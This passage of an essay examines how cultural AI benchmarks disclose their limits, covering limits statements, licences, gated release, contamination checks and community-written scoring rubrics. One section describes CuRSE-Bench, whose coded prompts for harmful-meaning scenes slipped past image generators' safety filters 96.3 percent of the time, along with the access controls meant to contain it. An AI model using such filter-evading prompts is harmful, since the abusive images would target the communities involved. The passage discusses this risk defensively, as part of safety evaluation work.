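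OpenAI warns against ranking languages by their scores, because the questions differ from one language to the next. It also warns about comparisons between its own models and others. It kept only questions that most of its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5) had failed to answer acceptably, which could put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI gives a reason for both caveats, and each addresses a mistake that readers are likely to make. But its announcement also compares GPT-5 with other leading models and breaks the results down by language, so a reader who skips to the results could make both mistakes.

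OpenAI instead recommends using IndQA to track progress within a family of models, but the filter complicates this as well. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer half of a large set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If developers keep only the questions the old model failed, the old model scores 0 and the new one about 50 percent, although neither is better. IndQA's filter is milder because it depended on a majority of several models and used GPT-5 for part of the filtering. Some of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may still come from the selection. OpenAI qualifies its claim of progress, but the only bias it names is against its own models, whereas here the filter could favor the newest one.

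The announcement covers the field list's items on scoring and supported comparisons well, but gives little information about the people involved. It omits the experts' pay, the number of experts for each language and how closely the grading model agrees with them. The experts it profiles include a Telugu actor with over 750 films and a chess grandmaster. They can judge questions about film or chess, but are a less obvious choice for questions about everyday life, on which INDICA found that people in different regions of India often disagree.

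### How authors disclose limits now

Zhou and colleagues' survey of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 shows what authors choose to disclose in free-form text. The categories in the table overlap.

| Limitation that authors stated | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| The work covers only a small set of cultures | 40 |
| The proxy captures too little of culture or is too coarse | 37 |
| The proxy is too coarse to show differences within a group | 28 |
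| The data may record stereotypes as knowledge | 14 |
| The data are static, while culture changes | 12 |

These figures count only the limitations that papers admitted. Few datasets cover more than a small part of the world's cultures, so many of the 60 percent of papers that did not mention limited coverage probably had it too. Most of the papers that admitted a risk of stereotypes offered data for aligning models, so their warnings concern steering, the use in which a stereotype can do the most damage. Zhou and colleagues present the survey as illustrative, and authors may have started disclosing more since 2024.

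Evidence from model cards supports the same conclusion. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14 percent of AI model cards mention risks and that 96 percent of those were identical. It credits the study behind RiskRAG, a tool that drafts risk reports. However, *RiskRAG* (Pooja S. B. and colleagues, 2025) found that 96 percent of the cards that mention risks copied the content from a small set of cards, so the copies could differ from one another. The two percentages mean that roughly one model card in 180 has a discussion of risks that was not copied (0.14 × 0.04 = 0.0056). Some of the copying may be reasonable, since a lightly modified model inherits most of the risks of the model it is based on. These figures are evidence about how people fill in model cards, not about cultural benchmarks.

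The best evidence on benchmarks comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had information for three of the 28 fields in their format, or 10.7 percent. But their database held a benchmark card for only 211 of the 635, so the typical benchmark had none, and its paper may well contain details that the software never collected. The figure is better read as a measure of how little information accompanies a score where people compare models.

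Developers also disclose little about how they ran the tests. Of the results in the database, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat them, such as the temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published a result. The outside parties' entries included 16.6 percent of the settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Vladimirova and colleagues found that technical reports vary widely in how they cover bias. Mixtral's report gives results on BBQ and a second bias test, GPT-5's notes an evaluation on BBQ, and the report for DeepSeek's third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

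Writing cards by hand takes time, so Hofmann and colleagues automated it. Their software collects a benchmark's paper and online records and has a language model write the card. It then splits the card into single statements, checks each against the sources, and sends those with weak support back to a model or a person for correction. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a card can pass this check and still mislead. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with some questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese contains no false statement but omits the two main languages.

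The problem is more serious for cultural benchmarks, because the software can only retrieve what someone has written. If the authors never mentioned that all their annotators lived in the capital, no search of their paper will find it. Automation can fill in the entries on size, format and licence, which would leave the authors more time for the entries that only they can supply.

### When a complete form passes for a good test

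Vladimirova and colleagues raise a strong objection to their own proposal. A standard card could turn into box-ticking and make a test seem objective, letting a company cite the card and change nothing. They reply that the card standardizes disclosure and does not define fairness. It shows which groups, prompts and judges the authors chose, so others can dispute those choices. They also concede that a company could pick flattering prompts and document them perfectly, and that the cards are worth little without independent scrutiny.

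The reply works for readers who open the card. Suppose the answer key for a benchmark of Nigerian values comes from five of the author's friends in Lagos. If the author discloses this, the card is complete and a critic can quickly reject the test. But a leaderboard that reduced the card to "documentation: 100 percent" would make the benchmark look better than an honestly documented competitor with a gap in its records. Reuel and colleagues partly guard against this by giving no grades or pass marks and stating that their completeness signal does not measure rigour. But the signal is still a number from 0 to 1, and people tend to rank things by whatever number they have. It would be safer to display the content of a few entries next to the score, as their summary view already does in part with a line for the main caveat.

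Sokol and colleagues worry that a detailed list of weaknesses helps people game a benchmark. For cultural tests, disclosure seems worth that risk, because a developer who wants a higher score can find a shortcut like CulturalBench's country-name clue without help, but an ordinary buyer probably needs to be told about it.

Some evidence suggests that better documentation changes decisions. RiskRAG draws on 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents to draft a report of a model's risks for each use. In a study with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, Pooja S. B. and colleagues found that these reports led participants to choose models more carefully for a given application. Because the reports were tied to particular uses, the result supports specific entries over general disclaimers. The reports covered models, however, and it is not yet known whether a limits statement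 on a cultural benchmark would have the same effect.

### A worked statement for GlobalOpinionQA

GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from Anthropic, is a good test case because its authors described its limits candidly, but mostly where few users will look. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents the dataset's 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, the data give the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option.

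To score a model m against a country c, the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each option and compute

S = (1/n) Σ (1 − JSD(Pₘ, P_c)),

where Pₘ and P_c are the model's and the country's distributions on a question, JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance described earlier, and the sum runs over n questions. They tested one model, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback and a set of written principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Putting the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of the people who mainly speak these languages.

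Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers toward that country, but the result could be a caricature. About 31 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1 percent called it acceptable. When the model had to answer as someone from Russia, it gave 73.9 percent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable", and justified this with Russian family values and Orthodox morality. A user who saw only that the average similarity to Russia had risen would miss this.

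Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that the surveys were not designed for language models and that averaging by country hides variation within each country. Near the end, they add that opinions change and that they make no definitive claims about the ideal level of cultural representation. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) gives people who download the data much less information. Its two-sentence disclaimer says that the data were not designed for evaluating language models and that construct validity may be limited. The card has no entry for absent groups or unsuitable uses, and the data file has no column for the survey year or the number of respondents. Adding those two columns would probably help users more than a longer disclaimer.

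The statement below is an example based on the paper and the card. Anthropic has not issued it, and the prohibited uses are suggestions. The middle column contains the statement, which is about 250 words long, and the right-hand column gives the reason for each entry.

| Entry | Illustrative limits statement | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This dataset measures how closely a model's answers to 2,556 survey questions match those of people in different countries. The questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. | Readers may otherwise take the score for cultural understanding. |
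| Proxy | Culture means country here. The file has no separate results for regions, religions, ages or languages. | The authors concede that national averages hide variation. |
| Groups absent | Countries and people that the two surveys did not reach are missing. Not every country answered every question. | Two countries' scores may rest on different questions. |
| Respondents | Members of the public answered for themselves. See the original surveys for sampling and any payment. | The data inherit the surveys' recruitment, which the card does not describe. |
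| Disagreement | The file keeps each country's percentages but omits the number of respondents, so users cannot calculate sampling error. | A 60–40 split means less if few people answered. |
| Date and language | World Values Survey answers date from 2017–2022. Pew questions carry no year. The text is in English; native speakers should check translations. | Opinions change, and the authors had to check their own model's translations. |
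| Scoring rule | The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions, so 1 is a perfect match. It ignores the order of options. | Neighbouring and opposite answers on a scale count as equally different. |
| Reliability | The published results cover one model. Before comparing models, vary the wording and option order and report the spread. | Small changes to a prompt can reorder models that are nearly tied. |
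| Supported | Under a stated prompt, a model's answers are closer to one country's than another's, on questions both countries answered. | This keeps the paper's main comparison and makes it fairer. |
| Unsupported | A high score does not show that a model understands a country, represents its minorities or serves its people well. Nor does it make the model better: the authors set no ideal level of representation. | The Russian example shows how a closer match can still be a caricature. |
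| Prohibited uses | Do not use the data to replace a survey, to guess someone's views from nationality, or to train a model that you will test on them. The licence excludes commercial use. | National percentages do not describe individuals, and a model trained on the questions needs a different test. |

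## Limits on use, controlled release and outside review

A list of prohibited uses, like the one suggested for GlobalOpinionQA, works only if people choose to obey it. For stronger control, benchmark authors can attach legal terms to the data or withhold part of it. They can also let outsiders examine the benchmark before or after publication, because its answer key may contain errors even if access is restricted.

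### Ways to make a limit hold

| Means | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Anyone can download the data, on terms such as a ban on training models | People ignore the terms or never read them |
| Signed agreement | Applicants give their names and purpose, and sign before they receive the data | Someone who signed passes the file on |
| Withheld items | The authors keep some questions or answers private | Outsiders can't check what they can't see |
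| Staged release | The authors publish a sample and give the rest only to approved users | The sample may not resemble the rest |
| Versions and retirement dates | Each change gets a new version number, and scores stop counting after a set date | Old copies stay in circulation |

### CuRSE-Bench's gated release

Jang and colleagues plan to combine several of these measures for CuRSE-Bench, their collection of prompts for ordinary-looking scenes with a harmful local meaning. In a test on some of the prompts, 96.3 percent got past the text and image filters they tried with five image generators, compared with 0.6 to 55.2 percent for published attacks built to evade such filters. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the prompts evade filters, because a filter that looks for nudity won't flag a picture of a man in a green cap. Even so, their caution is justified, because a large, organised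 set of such prompts could help someone produce abusive images that moderators miss.

The public gets the paper, with a few dozen example prompts, and the instructions for the judges. Any open preview of the data would include prompts but omit the explanation of why each scene is harmful and the rating of how hard it is to decode. The full records would be available only through gated access, to identifiable researchers at vetted institutions who want the data for safety evaluation and sign a research-use agreement. Nobody receives the generated images. The data licence is non-commercial and forbids using the data to train or fine-tune generative models, or to harass or target anyone.

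Withholding the explanations probably protects less than it seems to. The codes come from public catalogues, so a capable chatbot could supply many of the missing meanings, and a person who wants to insult their neighbours already knows the local code. Withholding them does deny outsiders a ready-made lookup table. Jang and colleagues make the same distinction between naming a few codes in a paper and supplying the documented meaning of all 10,709 prompts.

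The access restrictions also keep out some of the people best placed to find mistakes. A follower of Santa Muerte who objects to the saint's image being treated as a sign of crime would need to read the withheld explanation to dispute it, but she is unlikely to work at a vetted research institution. The non-commercial licence could exclude the companies whose filters the benchmark is meant to improve. Jang and colleagues could solve the first problem by letting community organisations apply for access, and the second by making an exception for internal safety tests.

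### The covenant planned for CIVIQ

In *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values*, Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025) propose stricter rules for CIVIQ, their planned benchmark for Black adults in the United States. Their survey would record sensitive traits, including disability, sexual orientation and past imprisonment or contact with the justice system. They expect that some Black people will object to giving outsiders such broad access to their values and experiences.

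The researchers' answer is a community data covenant, a set of rules for both the dataset and any model derived from it. It would prohibit:

- surveillance and predictive policing
- immigration and law enforcement
- insurance and credit scoring
- tenant screening and employment background checks
- any other punitive use

Users would have to submit a statement of their intended use, their safeguards and the benefit to the community before getting access. The team would publish a leaderboard and a sample of the questions, and share the full dataset only under an agreement that enforces the covenant and requires users to report back. Each release would come with a data card.

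The bans are specific enough that a landlord or police department could tell whether it was breaking them. But the plan does not specify who would approve applications, whether Black respondents would have a vote, or what would happen to someone who broke the rules. The covenant would also be hard to apply to people who use the data indirectly. A developer might train a general chatbot on the data for a permitted purpose, and a landlord who has never heard of CIVIQ might then use that chatbot to screen tenants.

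CIVIQ also shows why benchmarks need outside review as well as access rules. Erin Reddick, one of the three authors, works at ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot built around Black history and culture. The team plans to write the knowledge questions with ChatBlackGPT's help, then test both general and culturally informed models. If ChatBlackGPT is one of the models tested, it could have an advantage on questions it helped to draft. Black historians and educators would vet the topics, which should catch factual errors, but someone with no stake in ChatBlackGPT should check for this advantage.

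The payment scheme needs a similar check. To keep their answers anonymous, respondents would earn coins instead of giving contact details, but they would have to show photo identification to redeem the coins. An outside reviewer could ask whether the organisers would be able to link that identification to the answers.

### The case for releasing everything

Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach with ScopeBench and released all the data, code and model outputs. They acknowledge that a detailed record of models' failures could help people exploit them, but judge that the benefit of letting anyone check the work outweighs this risk.

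The benchmark's openness lets outsiders test some of its weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both wrote the false statements and graded the replies, so it might have favoured some models. Liang and colleagues had two judges from other companies regrade a sample, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Anyone can repeat this check with a different judge because the replies and grades are public. Readers can also see where annotators disagreed. All three agreed on 93.0 percent of the universal norms, leaving roughly 68 that at least one did not accept as universal. A critic who doubts that a norm applies to everyone could start with those.

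The drawback is that developers can train on all 3,323 labelled norms, which would spoil the test. I think both teams chose reasonably, because a false claim about table manners is less dangerous than a ready-made coded insult. CuRSE-Bench could still publish more, such as the judges' scores for every prompt and the reviewers' votes, without giving away the key. It could also let two or three independent laboratories rerun the study with full access.

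Some authors want people to train on their data. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a list of cultural items such as dishes, festivals, clothes and landmarks from 29 countries. The team, mostly from Google, published a sample with a data card and offers it for both evaluating and steering models. They urge users to test any resulting model for safety, fairness and cultural appropriateness before deploying it.

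Using SCALE to train models conflicts with using it to test them. Stepanyan and colleagues used it to count which countries' items models mention when a question names no country, and items from the United States appeared far more often than those from any other country. A model trained on SCALE's items might mention more of the listed Ghanaian dishes without learning anything else about Ghana. Stepanyan and colleagues could avoid this by assigning half the items to training and keeping the other half for testing.

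### Enforcement after data enters a training set

A licence is hardest to enforce against model developers, whose use of the data matters most. Suppose a student with approved access uploads a gated benchmark to a public website, a web crawler copies it, and a developer trains a model on the crawl. The university can discipline the student for breaking the access agreement, and the authors can ask the website to remove the file. But the developer never signed the agreement, so the authors would have to rely on copyright, which varies between countries and generally protects the wording of a question rather than the cultural fact it tests. Even if they won, the only sure way to remove the data's influence would be to retrain the model without it.

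A common way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to place a canary string, a random sequence of characters, in every copy of the data. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on the file. Failure to complete it proves little, because the developer may have removed the string or paraphrased the questions. A better test is to keep a random selection of the questions private. If a model gets 85 percent of the public questions right but only 60 percent of the private ones, it was probably trained on the public set.

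In practice, the people with the most power to enforce a limit are those who control something developers want. Leaderboard operators can refuse to list a model unless its developer declares what it was trained on. Conferences can reject papers that break a dataset's terms, and websites can remove copies of the dataset. None of this stops a company that keeps its training data secret and doesn't care about the leaderboard.

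### Versions and retirement dates

Cultural benchmarks need version numbers more than most, because their correct answers can change. Some of CuRSE-Bench's North American codes rest on a Canadian law on hate symbols that received assent only in June 2026. Jang and colleagues have also flagged the folk-saint prompts as needing new sources and possible reclassification as contested. If they remove those prompts, a filter's score for South America could rise without any change to the filter. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to include the version, and the authors should keep the old version available for checking earlier results.

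CIVIQ would suit a retirement date, since it will draw some of its topics from the previous 12 months of Black news media. Some of those topics will soon be out of date, while others, such as reparations and school funding, have been disputed for decades. The team could set an earlier retirement date for the topical questions and a later one for the rest. Authors can close the leaderboard for an old version and mark that version as unsuitable for new comparisons, although they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

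### Ethics boards and conference checklists

An ethics board is often the first outside body to review a benchmark. Such boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, but a benchmark can harm people who never took part. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A project may also get little scrutiny of the risks to its participants. The 26 reviewers for CuRSE-Bench were unpaid and looked at deliberately offensive material, yet the university's ethics office decided that the study did not need a board's review. The reviewers gave written consent after a warning about the content and could withdraw at any time.

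Conferences add another check when authors submit a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the work on cultural benchmarks, has a Responsible NLP checklist. It covers a paper's limitations and risks, the licence and intended use of its data, how the authors recruited and paid annotators, and the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. The ACL also requires a limitations section.

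NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a 16-question form. Authors answer yes, no or "not applicable" and justify each answer. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, reprint a version that links to the conference's 2025 policies. These are the questions most relevant to cultural data, with their answers:

| Topic | What the form covers | Answer for CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Whether the paper discusses them | Yes |
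| Safeguards | Protection for data or models with a high risk of misuse | No |
| New assets | Documentation of new data, code or models | Not applicable |
| Crowdworkers and human subjects | Instructions to participants, and their pay | Not applicable |
| Ethics review | Risks to participants, and board approval | Not applicable |

CALM is a method for making a language model adapt to different cultures. In an informative answer on limitations, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed cultural dimensions may reduce cultures to a supposed essence, and that their training data may reinforce dominant norms. On safeguards, they say they use only public data without personal information, and promise usage guidelines "when releasing the model". Under new assets, however, they state that the paper releases no new datasets or pre-trained models. Both answers could be true if the model is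 released later, but it would then reach users after the review of its safeguards had ended.

The answer on human subjects shows a bigger gap. It is correct, because Shen and colleagues recruited nobody, but their method learns from existing cultural datasets, and the form does not require them to report who labelled those datasets. The form also has no question on annotators' backgrounds or how authors merged conflicting answers, so a team could complete it honestly without revealing whose views its model learned.

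The form is more useful for encouraging candour, because its guidelines tell reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations. The guidelines also call for paying at least the minimum wage in "the country of the data collector". For someone in Kerala who labels data for a London team, that could mean either the British rate or the Indian one.

### Positionality statements

A positionality statement can supply some of what these forms leave out. Jang and colleagues say they specialise in language technology and machine-learning safety and have no background in religious studies or the sociology of the regions they cover. They say this made them depend on sources they could find in English and in academic publications, and that their judgements about politics and religion are the least secure.

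Readers can see from this which results to doubt. Jang and colleagues also recalculated their main result without the political and religious prompts, where their judgements were weakest and which make up 36 percent of the culture-specific set. The average gap between the regional and culture-blind judges fell from 0.82 to 0.62 points, so the result does not depend entirely on those prompts.

Admitting that no reviewer knows every country in a region is honest, but it cannot replace the missing expertise. The paper gives Santa Muerte and Jesús Malverde as examples of South American folk saints, but both are best known in Mexico, and the two volunteers who checked the South American prompts came from Brazil and Argentina. The benchmark also places Pakistan in its Middle Eastern group, whose three volunteers were from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. People from Mexico and Pakistan still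 need to check those prompts.

### Scoring rules written with communities

Outsiders can also help decide what a good answer is before anyone builds the test. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did this with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. They chose six objects, including a guide cane, a braille notetaker and the mridangam, a drum.

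In hour-long online workshops, participants examined photographs and AI-generated images, or heard descriptions of them. They explained whether each image could represent the object to the public, then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these comments into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. An image counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

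Participants disagreed about 33 percent of the images. The researchers left out any feature that was highly contested, such as red reflective tape on a cane, so canes with and without the tape can pass. This protects minority preferences better than a majority vote would, because nobody's preferred cane fails. But it discards the objections of anyone who thought the tape was wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may reproduce dominant views.

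The team also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, overlapped substantially with the community's. However, its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person, and its rubric for the mridangam omitted the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. This is good evidence that participation can correct errors in a scoring rule, although the team judged its own rubrics against the chatbot's and did not have outsiders compare them without knowing which was which.

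Participants also had preferences that no factual source could settle. Braille notetakers commonly have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard, but blind participants consistently preferred images of the braille one, partly because showing it supports their campaign for accessible technology. A rule based on that preference would measure whether a picture matches how people want to be seen rather than whether it is accurate. Both aims are legitimate, but the documentation should state which one a score reflects.

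When a team member applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the participants' majority view for more than 80 percent of the workshop images. Those views had shaped the rubrics, so this is a weak test. The researchers then had a person and GPT-4o each apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. The last column of the table, calculated from the first, shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the person. All figures are percentages.

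| Object | Passed by the person | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Agreement ranged from 78 to 88 percent, but rejecting everything would have done at least as well for five of the six objects. GPT-4o agreed with the person 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether the dots formed valid braille. An automated judge can therefore fail to apply a criterion even when a community has specified it exactly. Newer models may recognize such details more accurately, so anyone reusing the method should repeat this check for each criterion.

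### What carries over to text

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues state that their rubrics are specific to the setting where they were developed. A guide-cane rubric made with people in Tanzania, for example, might have different criteria. The procedure is easier to reuse than the criteria. A team testing written answers could also ask people what a good answer should do, write criteria with them, and only then decide whether a model can apply those criteria reliably.

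The study drops contested points from its rubrics, which suits images better than text. People mostly agree that a drum needs its membrane, and a judge can look for it in the picture. Advice about marriage or prayer has few features that people agree on and a judge can check, and a good answer depends on who is asking. Without its contested points, a rubric on family life would have little of interest left. The all-or-nothing rule would also be too harsh, because an otherwise helpful answer would fail for one clumsy phrase. Such rubrics should work best for practical questions, such as how to play pallanguzhi or offer help to someone with a guide cane.

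### Social scientists and Indigenous data

The proposal by AlKhamissi and colleagues to involve social scientists and communities from the start is still untested, but CuRSE-Bench's folk-saint prompts are an example in its favour. Jang and colleagues relied on news and legal sources, and later concluded that they also needed religious-studies sources. A scholar of religion could have raised this before the prompts were written. But social scientists can also be outsiders, so members of the group still need to be involved.

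The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, go further than consultation. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the open data movement, which tends to favour as much sharing as possible and pays little attention to who holds power over the data.

Authority to control is the CARE principle that is hardest for a benchmark to meet. It would let an Indigenous people decide whether anyone may build a test from its stories or customs, who may use the test, and when to withdraw it. The covenant for CIVIQ resembles CARE in its concern for benefit and harm, but does not define the community's authority. CARE is also difficult to apply to other groups. Many Indigenous peoples have governing bodies that can negotiate for them, although members may dispute those bodies' decisions. Blind people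 in the UK and Black Americans have many organisations, but none can consent for everyone.

### Who speaks, who benefits and who disagrees

That difficulty applies to most claims about participation. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and treat them as experts on their own experience, not as representatives. The eight participants can explain why a boat's stern matters, but a developer who advertised the result as approved by Kerala would be misusing the study.

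The payments also raise a question of fairness. Participants in the UK received £75 and those in India 500 rupees, which was less than £5 at the time. Lower prices in India explain only part of the difference. The fees for all six rubrics came to less than £900, so most of the cost of such work is probably the researchers' time, which is hard to scale up to thousands of communities. The researchers suggest first showing people a rubric written by a model, and holding workshops only if they find serious faults in it. This would save money, but people shown a finished draft may correct its details without questioning its aims.

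Participation becomes extractive when researchers take people's knowledge and give little back. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues recognise this risk in their own one-off workshops, where participants had no ownership of the results. They also warn that taking part may not lead to better images in any product. In a fairer arrangement, researchers would pay participants properly, tell them how developers will use the rubric, and give them some control over later versions.

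Projects also deal with dissent in quite different ways. Stepanyan and colleagues had three people from the relevant country check the less popular items that a model had proposed for SCALE, and kept an item if even one of them recognised it. ScopeBench required two of three annotators to agree. Suppose each annotator independently has a 30 percent chance of knowing a genuine regional dish, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving an invented one:

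| Rule | Genuine regional dish kept (%) | Invented dish kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One of three approves | 66 | 14 |
| Two of three approve | 22 | 0.7 |
| All three approve | 3 | 0.01 |

SCALE's rule keeps far more regional culture and also lets in more errors. That suits a list meant to widen coverage, but not a list of norms that supposedly bind everyone. Both kinds of list should include the votes, so that users can apply a stricter or more lenient rule.

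### Whether any of this changes later use

There is almost no direct evidence that these practices change what people do with a benchmark. Jang and colleagues described a planned release, and CIVIQ had no data when its covenant appeared. The papers on ScopeBench, SCALE and the image rubrics do not examine how people later used them. The comparison with GPT-4o shows that participation can improve a scoring rule, but no developer in that study changed a model because of it. The closest evidence is probably the RiskRAG experiment, in which risk reports made people choose models more carefully, but it tested documentation rather than licences or gated access.

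Authors could publish how many people applied for access, how many they refused and what the successful applicants later produced. They could also randomly divide a new benchmark into an open part, a part with a licence that forbids training, and a gated part. If later models improved equally on all three, the restrictions would have made no visible difference to training. If models improved more on the open part than on the licensed one, that would suggest developers had respected the licence. If models improved less only on the gated part, developers had probably ignored the licence.
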